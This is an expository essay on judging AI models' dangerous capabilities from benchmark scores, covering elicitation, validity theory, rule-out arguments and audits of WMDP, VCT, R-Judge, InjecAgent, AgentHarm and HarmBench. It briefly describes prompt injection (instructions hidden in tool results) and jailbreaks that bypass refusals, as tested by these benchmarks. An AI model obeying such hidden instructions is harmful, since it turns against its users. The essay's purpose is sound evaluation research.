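# Rating AI Dangerous Capabilities from Benchmark Scores: When Elicitation Is Needed

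## Benchmark scores, dangerous capabilities and elicitation

A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI model that could materially help someone cause severe harm, whether or not the model would use it unprompted. The usual examples are helping to make biological or chemical weapons and helping to break into computer systems. Developers and governments test new models for such abilities and rate them, and the ratings can determine which safeguards a model needs or whether it goes on sale. Part of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Benchmarks are cheap to run and make models easy to compare, but they give only indirect evidence about the harm a model could help cause, which is easy to overlook when the results are percentages in a table.

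### One multiple-choice question

Suppose a chemistry question describes a mixture that contains an unwanted by-product and asks which of four laboratory techniques would remove it. The question contains nothing secret, and an advanced student or anyone with the right textbook might know the answer.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public benchmark whose chemistry part has 408 questions of roughly this type, with four options each. Their topics range from general chemistry through purification to procurement. Experts wrote the questions to cover precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous information. They removed sensitive and export-controlled material, so a model can get a perfect score without knowing any of it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a recent model, uses the chemistry questions to assess knowledge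 relevant to chemical weapons, but notes that they test neither interactive help nor the use of knowledge in a multistep task.

Suppose a model answers 312 of the 408 questions correctly, or 76.5%. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports that score for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. What else would have to be true to conclude from the score that the model could help a novice cause serious harm?

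A high score on a multiple-choice chemistry benchmark shows that a model could help a novice only if several conditions hold. The score must reflect more than luck with the particular questions, which is the only condition the score sheet can be used to check. The model must have answered from knowledge of chemistry, rather than by having seen the questions in training or eliminating implausible options. It must be able to produce that knowledge without being given four options, because a novice with a real problem doesn't know what the options are. The novice must be able to get past the model's refusals. The knowledge must also be what the novice lacked, since a correct fact does little for someone who can't obtain the materials or work safely in a laboratory, and nothing for someone who could have found it with a search engine.

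### What the terms mean

The WMDP questions form a static benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions that a model answers in one response each. A program or a person scores the answers against a key or a rubric. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) attributes the format's appeal to its fixed input and single reference answer, which put every model under the same conditions. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use "benchmark" more broadly, for standardised tests on any fixed set of tasks, including tasks that static benchmarks exclude because a model works through many steps at a computer.

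Capability elicitation is the work that testers do after training to bring out what a model can do. They may reword the prompt, give the model tools, let it compute for longer, or train it further on the subject, which is known as fine-tuning. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) ties the standard to an adversary: the score to look for is the one that a motivated bad actor could probably reach with a comparable amount of such work. When a test yields less than the relevant users could get from the same model, the result is under-elicitation. (Risk analysts also speak of elicitation when they draw probability estimates out of human experts. That is a different activity.)

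In interactive testing, later inputs depend on what the model has done so far, as when a chemist questions a model and follows up on its answers. An interactive test doesn't need a human tester or an open-ended task. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, makes heavy use of "capture the flag" challenges, which its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes. The model has to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. It works through a scaffold, software that gives it tools and helps it recover from errors. The target can be identical for every model, and a program can do the scoring, but what the model reads after each command depends on the commands it has already run. A fixed hacking challenge is therefore interactive, unlike a fixed list of hacking questions, which is a static test.

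For the same reason, *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) records two properties separately: whether the model picks from given options or writes its own answer, and how many turns the exchange has. It also counts the model's tools and inference budget (the tokens or queries it may use) among the background conditions of the result.

An interactive test is not necessarily sound. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026) compares the memorising of static benchmarks to a similar fault in interactive ones, where a system can do well without the skill being tested if it learns a simulated user's predictable behaviour or shortcuts in the scoring.

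### From answers to a danger rating

The route from 312 right answers to a danger rating has four steps:

1. from the answers to a score;
2. from the score to the model's ability under the tested conditions;
3. from ability under test to the ability that a relevant person could obtain from the model;
4. from obtainable ability to a danger rating.

Scoring the answers is mostly routine. If the questions are a random sample from a larger pool of similar ones, the standard error of a proportion *p* on *n* questions is √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*). For Llama 4 Maverick, which scored 76.5% on 408 chemistry questions, the standard error is 2.1 percentage points, and a 95% interval extends about four points either way. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives a margin of 4.2 points. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 73.3% in the same comparison, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Code World Model,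 a coding model, scored 64.6%, and chance is unlikely to explain a gap of twelve points. Evaluators must also decide whether a refusal counts as a wrong answer, since gpt-oss-120b declined 1.7% of the chemistry questions, or about seven.

It is less clear how well the score measures ability. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) gives the example of WMDP, where a model may choose the right option by guessing, by eliminating wrong ones, or by understanding all four. Suppose the model knows a fraction *k* of the answers and guesses blindly among four options on the rest. Its expected score is *k* + (1−*k*)/4, so a score of 76.5% implies that it knows about 69% of the answers. If it can always eliminate two wrong options before guessing, the expected score becomes *k* + (1−*k*)/2, and the same 76.5% implies that it knows 53%. If some of the questions were in the training data, even 53% may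 overstate its ability in chemistry.

A test may also fail to show what a person could get out of the model. The Beam test used a "zero-shot" likelihood protocol, in which the prompt contains no worked examples and the software compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the options instead of having it write an answer. The model therefore cannot reason in writing, look anything up or try again, but an ordinary chat user may be able to have it do all three. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that leaves out how the testers elicited the capability is really a claim about a testing configuration. The user matters too, because a novice with a chat subscription and a state laboratory with its own copy of the model can obtain different things from it. UK AISI aims to match its elicitation effort to the risk, with more specialised work where the worry is a well-resourced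 attacker. Nobody has settled how much effort is enough.

Even firm evidence of what a model can be made to do does not settle its danger rating. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols, a far more practical skill than answering four-option multiple-choice questions. They still report substantial uncertainty about the effect on real risk, since equipment, regulated materials and difficult procedures may stop a novice anyway. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes measuring what a person and a model can accomplish together. UK AISI holds that test results do not translate into assessments of risk without risk modelling, which means tracing a specific path from a measured ability to a real harm.

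Inferring dangerous capabilities from benchmark scores can produce errors in both directions. Lucky guesses and leaked questions raise a score, while bare prompts and refusals lower it. The same test can overstate what a model knows and understate what a determined user could get it to do, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

### Ruling a capability in and ruling it out

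The claim that a model has a dangerous capability (a rule-in claim) needs different evidence from the claim that it lacks that capability (a rule-out claim).

Let *s*(*e*) be the model's performance on a task under elicitation method *e*, and let *E* be the set of all methods available to some person. The best performance that person can get is the maximum of *s*(*e*) over *E*. A test tries only one or a few of these methods, so its result is at or below the maximum, measurement error aside. A high result therefore proves that the maximum is high, but a low result is very weak evidence that the maximum is low.

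An unaided success therefore shows that the model can do that item. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, call this a lower bound on capability. On four-option questions, however, guessing gets about one in four right, so only a pattern over many questions counts as evidence. A single success is enough when the task is to find a well-hidden flag, because a model won't find one by luck. Success on a test item also doesn't show that the model is dangerous. As Barnett and Thiergart observe, a model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably answer about 60% of further questions from that set, but real attacks are not drawn from it. Similarly, a benchmark can firmly establish that a model answers hard chemistry questions while leaving open whether it could help a novice cause serious harm.

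An unaided failure is harder to interpret. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) separates several causes that can't be distinguished from a benchmark score: the model may lack the ability, it may have misunderstood what the user wanted, or its safety training may keep it from showing what it can do. The testing may also have been weak. GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities (a common kind of memory error) in one cybersecurity benchmark, but the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt once other researchers gave it a better scaffold. Anyone who had ruled out the capability based on the 5% score would have been badly wrong.

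Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capability. As a general claim, this seems right, because nobody can try every method, including those not yet invented. For human misuse, though, they allow a narrower conclusion, because testers only need to get more out of the model than attackers would, rather than reach its full potential. Testers can have advantages that attackers lack, such as fine-tuning or a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions without refusing harmful requests. If the model fails despite these advantages, that is stronger evidence of what attackers cannot do. The word "unaided" matters in a rule-in claim because a success that depended on such advantages may lie outside a novice's *E*.

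*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) describes what this kind of bounded rule-out argument would require for cyberattacks. The testers document their elicitation and submit the report and transcripts to independent review. Fine-tuning results help show that the elicitation was adequate, and a cautiously low threshold leaves room for error. Barnett and Thiergart accepted the principle but thought the 2024 evaluations fell well short of it. They also pointed out that the testers' advantage largely disappears once a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, leak or become public. A low WMDP score from a bare prompt does not come close to meeting these conditions.

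### Who relies on the ratings

Companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on such evaluations, according to Bengio and colleagues. Developers' main instrument is the safety framework, a set of if-then commitments. If a model reaches a stated capability threshold, the company applies stated safeguards or holds the model back. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025. In the report's comparison of them, two developers, xAI and Magic, set thresholds directly on benchmark scores.

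Several times that year, developers strengthened safeguards because they could not rule out that a model had dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 had not found definitive evidence that the model had reached the relevant threshold, but the company released it under stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that further testing would find such evidence. OpenAI took the same precaution with ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5-Thinking.

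Laws such as the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 in some cases require developers to share information about risks. Government institutes also test models themselves, often before release, to check developers' claims and to warn their own governments. UK AISI considers the science too young for its tests to certify a model as safe, and it advises against making strong claims from automated tests alone. It prefers to test in stages, starting with quick automated tests that take a few days. A worrying or surprising result leads to manual elicitation, then to full questioning by experts and perhaps to a human uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model. A misleadingly high score on the automated tests adds some weeks of work, whereas a misleadingly low one ends the inquiry. The institute considers how often the quick tests miss something in this way to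 be still an open scientific question.

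## What makes a capability rating valid

Llama 4 Maverick's 76.5% on the WMDP chemistry questions is good evidence that the model would do well on similar questions, but not that it could help a novice cause serious harm. Psychologists had the same problem with intelligence and personality tests, and the theory of validity they developed in response applies to AI benchmarks with little change.

### Validity belongs to a claim

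In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) used the word "construct" for an attribute, such as anxiety, that nobody can observe directly but that a psychologist postulates and assumes to show up in test performance. In their example, scores on a test X correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. Predicting sweating takes little more than that figure, but claiming that X measures proneness to anxiety also requires dealing with rival explanations. X might measure academic ambition, for instance, since ambitious students would also sweat over a failed exam. If researchers then found that X correlates at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and hardly at all with vocational aims or social class, the first result would fit the anxiety interpretation and the second would make ambition an unlikely explanation.

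The ability to help with chemical weapons is a construct too. Nobody can check a model's score against the real outcome, because that would mean letting someone try to build a weapon. An evaluator has to work out what else should be true if the score reflects the dangerous ability, then test those predictions. For instance, scores should rise when a developer trains the model on the relevant chemistry, and should barely change when someone shuffles the answer options. High-scoring models should also be more useful to chemists working on harmless problems of similar difficulty. If a prediction fails, Cronbach and Meehl give three possible explanations: the test may not measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction may be wrong, or the experiment may have been flawed. They concluded that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

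*Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) describes how to check a claim based on test scores. The evaluator states the claim, writes out every inference and assumption between the test responses and the claim, and checks whether the chain is complete and each link plausible. The four steps from 312 right answers to a danger rating form such a chain. Ambitious claims need more support than modest ones, though they also tend to be more useful.

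Kane also separates the interpretation of a score from its use. Evidence that WMDP measures knowledge of chemistry isn't enough to justify using the scores either to choose which models a company's chemists should question in person or to decide that a model needs no safeguards. Justifying a use also requires considering its consequences. The psychologist Samuel Messick's definition of validity, quoted in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, includes the actions that people base on scores. The statement "WMDP is a valid benchmark" is therefore too vague to check until someone specifies what the scores are supposed to show and what they are for.

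### Kinds of evidence

Reliability is the degree to which a score stays the same when nothing relevant has changed. If a model solves 12 of 40 hacking challenges on Monday and 21 on Tuesday under identical conditions, neither result is a good basis for a rating. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it is hard to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do something dangerous, partly because results are sensitive to the particular examples and prompt. Researchers often neglect the problem. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Even a perfectly reliable score can fail to measure capability. A model that declines every question about pathogens will score zero each time, regardless of what it knows.

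A test has content validity if its items are a fair sample of the tasks that matter. Cronbach and Meehl's method is to define the whole range of tasks, then sample from it systematically. For biological weapons, the range would include planning, obtaining materials and laboratory work, so a set of questions about virus genetics would cover only a small part of it. WMDP excludes the most sensitive material, so its questions can't be a fair sample of dangerous knowledge either.

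Convergent validity is agreement between different measures of the same ability. If a written test of laboratory troubleshooting measures that skill, models that do well on it should also do well when virologists question them in conversation. Agreement between very different measures is stronger evidence, as Cronbach and Meehl pointed out. Three multiple-choice tests might agree only because they share a flaw.

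Discriminant validity requires that a measure not simply track a measure of something else. A cyberattack benchmark that ranks models exactly as a general knowledge quiz does may be measuring general knowledge. This requirement is hard to apply to capabilities because general ability helps with hacking, so some correlation is expected. A more informative test is whether the benchmark still predicts success at practical hacking among models with equal general knowledge.

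Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts an outcome that matters. For example, researchers could test whether models' scores on biology questions before release predict how much each model helps novices in a later laboratory trial. People care most about attacks, but attacks are too rare to study this way, so the trial has to stand in for them, and it needs validating too. Cronbach and Meehl had the same problem with psychiatrists' ratings, which might be no better than the tests they were supposed to check.

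External validity is the degree to which a result holds under real conditions. A model that breaks into a practice network may fail against a company whose staff notice the intrusion and respond. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) distinguishes this from internal validity, which is whether the score reflects the underlying ability. The same fault can be a problem of either kind, depending on what the score is meant to measure. Suppose a token limit cuts a model off halfway through a hacking task. If the score is meant to measure what the model can do, it is too low, which is a problem of internal validity. If it is only meant to measure what the model does with that scaffold and inference budget, it is correct, but applying it to an attacker with a larger budget raises a problem of external validity.

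### What a rule-out claim assumes

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, wrote out the chain of inference behind a rule-out claim. Evaluators think of ways in which the model could cause harm, design proxy tasks (safer tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones) and try to get the model to do them. If it can't, they infer that it is probably safe to release. The inference needs three assumptions:

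1. the evaluators have considered all the relevant routes to harm;
2. a model must be able to do the proxy task in order to do the dangerous one;
3. the evaluators have drawn out enough of the model's ability.

Failure at a proxy task rules out a dangerous capability only if every model with that capability can do the proxy task. To rule the capability in, every model that can do the proxy task must also have the capability. One test can rarely support both conclusions. A model that can't answer elementary questions about computer networks is unlikely to be able to run a sophisticated attack on one, but correct answers are very little evidence that it can. Breaking into a well-defended practice network is strong evidence of a dangerous capability. But a model that fails may still manage many lesser attacks, so a low score on a very hard benchmark is less reassuring than it looks.

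Barnett and Thiergart note that a proxy task no longer supports a strong safety argument if there is an unanticipated path to the harm. Suppose the harm is the theft of a company's customer records, and the proxy task is to exploit memory errors in software. A model that fails every item, even after experts have spent weeks on elicitation, may still be able to write a message that persuades an employee to reveal a password, which would let a thief take the records without exploiting a memory error.

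Suppose that before the test there was a 20% chance that the model could open the first route and, independently, a 15% chance that it could open the second. The chance that it could open at least one was 1 − 0.8 × 0.85, or 32%. If a flawless test shows that the model can't open the first route, a 15% chance remains, nearly half the original.

The evaluators could test a step that both routes share, such as finding the records once the thief is inside the network. That is a better proxy, but it misses a third route, in which the thief asks the employee to send the records. Otherwise, the evaluators can test each route separately or claim only that the model can't exploit memory errors. The evidence supports that narrow claim well, but the company presumably also wants to know whether the model could help someone steal its customer records in other ways.

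Barnett and Thiergart think that evaluators could justify the proxy assumption for human misuse if they understood the threats as well as the attackers do. They don't see how anyone could justify it for an AI system acting on its own, because the system might find a route that no human would take. It is similarly hard to show that an evaluation covers all the threats, because evaluators can't design a proxy task for a threat that nobody has imagined. In their companion paper, Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a language model trained partly on genomic data might spot biological threats that humans miss.

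The third assumption also depends on the source of the danger. For misuse, evaluators only have to outdo the attackers, but they can hardly know whether they have outdone a state, because information about what states can do is classified. If the worry is the model's own conduct, evaluators have no human attackers to compare themselves with and would have to get close to the limit of the model's abilities. Models can also pick up skills from material in the prompt. A model that fails each component of a task might succeed once someone supplies the missing instructions, so a list of failures on separate skills is weaker evidence than it seems.

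All three assumptions have to hold. An evaluator who is 90% confident in each should be only 73% confident in all three if they are independent, and between 70% and 90% confident otherwise. If one is false, the model's failure on the test no longer supports the claim that it is safe, though this doesn't show that the model is dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart want regulation to require developers to publish and justify their assumptions, with review by outside experts, and to halt development of high-risk systems when the justification is inadequate. One can accept the disclosure requirement while doubting the halt. Barnett and Thiergart would keep running tests even where nobody can justify the assumptions, because the results are informative, but they object to using those results as an argument for safety.

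### Two audits of safety benchmarks

In 2026, two research groups checked whether published safety benchmarks support the conclusions people might draw from them. Both audits concern safety behaviour (what a model is willing to do or able to resist doing), and neither measured a dangerous capability.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, asked whether a developer who is choosing a model to act as an agent could use one safety benchmark in place of another. They ran four benchmarks, with the official code and scoring, on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. Three of the benchmarks have results for the same 18 models. R-Judge presents a record of an agent's actions and asks the model whether they were unsafe. InjecAgent hides instructions in the material that the model's tools return and checks whether the model follows them. AgentHarm gives the model harmful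 tasks that take several steps. Each of the three puts a different model first (1 is the safest score):

| Model | Recognises harmless records (R-Judge) | Resists hidden instructions (InjecAgent) | Doesn't complete harmful tasks (AgentHarm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |

Llama-3.1-8B was the safest model on AgentHarm but recognised only 4% of R-Judge's harmless records as harmless. Wang and colleagues don't consider such disagreement a flaw in the benchmarks, because the two measure different behaviours. The problem arises when a developer reports one of the scores as a measure of an agent's overall safety.

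R-Judge's headline metric, F1, is also a problem because it can reward a model for calling everything unsafe. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). Of the 571 records, 52.7% are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.527 and an F1 of 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.690. Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, though all five could distinguish unsafe records from harmless ones to some extent. Even o3-mini scored only 0.702. The published figures for Llama-3.1-8B also imply an F1 of about 0.7, although it called almost everything unsafe. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on unsafe and harmless records, is 0.76 for o3-mini, 0.52 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.5 for the program that always answers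 "unsafe".

The audit also shows that comparing only a few models can easily mislead. With seven models, R-Judge and AgentHarm seemed to rank models in roughly opposite orders, with a rank correlation of −0.64 (−1 would mean exactly reversed rankings). With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in size, positive or negative.

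The researchers did find some convergent evidence. After an adjustment for general knowledge, AgentHarm scores correlated at +0.72 with safety on a separate test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's refusals. The two sets of scores should correlate, because both tests measure compliance with harmful requests. The estimate is based on 19 models, with an interval from +0.17 to +0.97. Each model had only one run per benchmark, and the researchers planned later stages after seeing earlier results, so they treat the whole analysis as exploratory.

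In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful behaviour. Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard reports one average score for HarmBench, and they investigated whether a single trait, a tendency to refuse harmful requests, lies behind that average. They adopted the psychologist Denny Borsboom's view of validity, which is stricter than Kane's. On this view, a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. They tested a consequence of the first condition, which is that if one trait drives the answers, a statistical model with one trait should predict them about as well as a model with several.

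The researchers used results from 81 AI models on 398 items. In each of five rounds, they fitted their statistical models to 80% of the responses and predicted the rest. The best one-trait version had a prediction error (log-loss, where lower is better) of 0.322. A version with separate traits for direct requests, requests set in a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text had an error of 0.258 and predicted better in all five rounds. The typical probability given to the actual result rose from about 72% to 77%.

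Copyright explains much of the difference. Whether a model reproduces a protected text depends largely on whether it memorised the text in training, which has little to do with a disposition to refuse. Without the copyright items, a version with two traits still beat a one-trait version every time, but only narrowly (0.278 against 0.293, or roughly 76% against 75%). A single score for the remaining items may therefore lose little information. Stewart and colleagues say this result doesn't establish two distinct traits.

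Their second test compared OpenAI and Anthropic models. Models with equal overall refusal ability differed by developer on 13 items, but only one such item remained when the researchers matched models on refusal ability within each of the three types of request. Averaging over different behaviours could have produced the original 13, though the test can't exclude real differences between the developers. It also used only 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic ones, and two language models judged all the answers.

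The checks used in these audits also apply to capability benchmarks, but the figures don't. Capability scores may well agree with one another better than safety scores do, because a stronger model tends to do better at most things. Before an evaluator replaces one biology benchmark with another, someone should still show that the two rank the same models similarly, using more than seven models. Evaluators should also compare a score with what a system with no relevant ability would get.

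An average score can hide differences that a danger rating has to reflect. For example, on a benchmark with 100 questions on planning and 100 on laboratory problems, a model that gets 95 and 45 right and a model that gets 70 and 70 right both score 70%. If a novice needs help with every stage, the first model's weakness in the laboratory may limit the danger. A trained biologist who lacks only a plan would get more help from the first model than from the second.

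Scores on either kind of benchmark can also partly reflect what the other kind measures. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well because it is incompetent. Capability tests usually count a refusal as a wrong answer, which can make a model seem less capable than it is. Nor can a safety score substitute for a capability rating. In Wang and colleagues' main set of models, general knowledge had almost no correlation with safety under jailbreaks (+0.08), so we can infer very little about how much a model knows from the fact that it refuses.

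### How much validation to ask for

If every rating had to come with all of this evidence, there might be very few ratings. Developers release new models every few months, a laboratory trial can take longer than that, and the best criterion, a real attack, is unavailable. Center for Assessment's *Advancing Contemporary Validity Theory and Practice* warns that elaborate requirements in educational testing can likewise overwhelm people and stop them from carrying out validity studies at all. According to *Reflections on a framework for validation five years on*, a century of theory has also not settled how much evidence, or what kind, establishes a claim to validity.

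According to Kane, not every claim needs every kind of evidence. To show that a new model beats its predecessor on a fixed set of questions, an evaluator needs repeated runs and a margin of error. To show that a model can break into a certain kind of system, a documented break-in is enough, and the evaluator doesn't have to show that the benchmark covers all of cybersecurity. The claim that a model could not materially help a novice is far more ambitious and needs all three of Barnett and Thiergart's assumptions. Cronbach and Meehl similarly held that a weakly validated test could suggest things for other evidence to confirm, but could not justify a final decision until it was better validated. Evaluators can use a quick benchmark this way to refer models for expert testing, provided that they don't end the inquiry when a model scores low.

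This answers the objection in principle, but "more ambitious claims need more support" doesn't specify how much more. A developer can also evade the requirement by claiming only that the model scored below a certain line on a certain benchmark, then releasing the model as though the more ambitious claim had been established. On Kane's account, validating the interpretation of a score does not validate its use, so the developer still needs evidence for the assumptions behind the decision to release.

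## What fixed test questions measure and miss

Developers use the fixed questions in WMDP and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) as evidence about dangerous capabilities. WMDP mostly tests what a model knows. VCT is closer to practical work because it tests what a model would advise when an experiment goes wrong.

### Two benchmarks and their scores

WMDP is based on threat models, which are accounts of the steps an attacker would need to take. Academics and consultants wrote questions that someone working through those steps might face, at a total cost of more than $200,000. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and two more checked the biology and chemistry parts for sensitive content. Coverage is deliberately uneven. For example, the biology part has little about releasing a pathogen, because such questions were judged too risky to publish.

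According to *The WMDP Benchmark*, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with an attack, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows. WMDP should therefore be better at ruling a capability out than at confirming it. The researchers withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to release, which let them check whether the public questions track more hazardous knowledge. Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B each scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public ones. The two scores also stayed close to each other after the researchers applied "unlearning", a procedure meant to remove knowledge from a trained model. This is some evidence that the public questions do track more hazardous knowledge, but it comes from only two models, and a trick that works on the public questions would probably work on the withheld ones too.

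Low scores are also becoming rare. In the original paper, Zephyr-7B scored 65.5% on the biology questions and Yi-34B scored 76.3%. In *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, four models scored between 78.1% and 86.4%, with Llama 4 Maverick the highest. If only low scores are informative, the test provides little information about models like these.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, created the VCT with the Center for AI Safety. Virologists wrote its questions, which cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting and leave out explicitly hazardous material. In the format that developers now use, each question lists four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects all the correct ones and no others. In the original results, the leading model scored 43.8%, while virologists answering within their own areas of expertise scored 22.1% (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares,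 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*).

*Beam Model Technical Report* gives more recent scores, comparing Reflection's Beam model with 12 other open-weight models (models that anyone can download). On the 107 text-only questions of the July 2026 version, GLM-5.2 got 56.4%, Inkling 1T 55.5% and Beam 52%, while experts got 21.1%. Code World Model got 23.8% on an earlier set of 101 text-only questions, where experts got 22%. These results don't form a single series, because the questions changed and the later tests left out those with images. The Beam comparison also has no closed models, so other current models might score higher than 56.4%.

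### Guessing and shortcuts

Rearranging the earlier formula for blind guessing gives the fraction *k* of the answers that a model knows, where *s* is its score and *m* is the number of options:

*k* = (*s* − 1/*m*) / (1 − 1/*m*).

For Code World Model's 78.1% on WMDP's biology questions, this gives (0.781 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 70.8%. The model answered about 994 of 1,273 questions correctly, and by this estimate about 93 of those answers were lucky guesses, leaving about 901. The correction never changes the order of the models, but it widens the gaps between them.

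The formula's weak point is its assumption that a model guesses at random when it doesn't know the answer. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right. If Code World Model used that rule whenever it didn't know the answer, 46% would replace 25% in the formula, and its estimated knowledge would fall to 59.4%.

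| Model | WMDP biology score | Estimated knowledge if it guesses blindly | Estimated knowledge if it picks the longest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5% | 54.0% | 36.1% |
| Yi-34B | 76.3% | 68.4% | 56.1% |
| Code World Model | 78.1% | 70.8% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2% | 77.6% | 68.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% | 81.9% | 74.8% |

The last column is only a rough estimate, since the rule may work better or worse on the questions a particular model doesn't know. The first two scores also come from a different scoring method, so the table isn't a good measure of progress.

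To reduce the problem, O'Brien and colleagues discarded every question that three language models could all answer correctly from the options alone. This removed 405 of the 1,273 questions, or nearly a third, and left 868. If the models had guessed independently and at random, all three would have been right on only about 20. Some of the 405 may still test knowledge, however. If only one of the options is a true statement about viruses, a model that knows virology can pick it without reading the question.

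The researchers also made a "cloze" version with 1,076 questions, which never shows the model the options together, so it can't compare them and has fewer shortcuts. Software measures the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, adjusts for length, and picks the answer with the highest result.

The multiple-choice and cloze versions of a test can give different results for the same model. O'Brien and colleagues trained models from scratch after removing text related to biological threats from the training data. These models did no better than chance on the cloze questions. Manipulating their internal activations to draw out correct answers worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice questions but failed on the cloze ones. The researchers suspect that the models had learned general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

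Another experiment from the same project gives stronger reason to doubt that the score measures knowledge. The researchers had a language model rewrite biology papers to make them false, expecting that training on them would lower scores. Instead, training the filtered models on these papers often raised their scores. Since false papers shouldn't teach correct facts, the researchers tentatively suggest that text that resembles biology writing made the models better at exploiting shortcuts in the test.

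### All-or-nothing answers

Luck matters much less on the VCT. A question with four statements has 16 possible selections, and one with ten has 1,024, so a blind guess rarely succeeds. But a model that judges only most of the statements correctly gets zero, the same as a model with no relevant knowledge.

Suppose every question had six statements, and people and models judged each one independently. Beam's 52% would then correspond to about 90% accuracy on individual statements, since 0.9⁶ is about 0.53, and the experts' 21.1% to about 77%. Beam's score is two and a half times the experts' score, but its accuracy per statement would be only 13 percentage points higher. The real questions don't meet these assumptions exactly, but the calculation shows how much of the apparent gap could come from the scoring rule.

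On Meta's private test of laboratory knowledge, Code World Model scored 69.5% on 200 questions with one correct answer and 28.7% on 100 questions with several. The questions were different, so differences in their difficulty may explain some of the gap. Still, a reader who saw only one score would get a very different impression of the model depending on which one it was.

### How the answers become a score

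For WMDP's chemistry questions, Reflection used the benchmark's own method, which compares the probabilities of the option letters and doesn't let the model write out an answer. If the probabilities are 31% for A, 29% for B, 22% for C and 18% for D, the software records A. The model then gets the same credit as one that was 99% sure if A is correct, and no credit if B is correct, even though a few lines of working might have led it to B.

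Meta let its models write out answers of up to 65,536 tokens (words or parts of words), which leaves plenty of room for reasoning. Code World Model got 64.6% on the chemistry questions this way, and Beam got 62.4% by the letter method. Chance could explain the 2.2-point difference, but even a larger one would be hard to interpret, because Code World Model could reason before answering and Beam couldn't. Reflection did let Beam reason at the highest available setting on its biology questions, so it measured knowledge of chemistry and biology in different ways.

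The letter method is quick, tests every model the same way, and always produces an answer, whereas a model that writes freely may refuse. But some models gain more from reasoning than others, so the method could change their ranking as well as their scores. Without a run of Beam that allows reasoning, nobody can say how much higher than 62.4% it would have scored.

When models write their answers freely, a formatting error looks the same as a lack of knowledge unless evaluators correct for it. In Reflection's biology tests, the instructions had a placeholder containing a dollar sign. Some models copied the sign into their answers, and the software treated clear answers as missing until Reflection fixed the problem. Meta used a language model to extract answers that Llama 4 Maverick and Code World Model had formatted badly.

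Open questions give the model no options to choose from. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen write in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* that UK AISI relies on them more than on multiple choice because they resemble the way people use chatbots and a model can't reach the answer by ruling out the alternatives. The answers are usually 100 to 400 words long. Having experts mark them all would cost too much, so another language model marks them, following guidance that experts wrote.

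The institute checks this automatic grader against human experts with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Its finished question sets typically score between 0.75 and 0.90. When the institute tests a much stronger model or an unfamiliar family of models, experts typically mark 50 of the new answers for each question set, because a grader that is reliable on a weak model's answers may not be reliable on a strong one's.

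Grading errors distort low scores the most, proportionally. Suppose a grader passes 5% of wrong answers and fails 5% of right ones. A true score of 40% becomes 41%, but a true score of 2% becomes 6.8%. An evaluator who wants to show that a model can do almost nothing therefore needs a very accurate grader.

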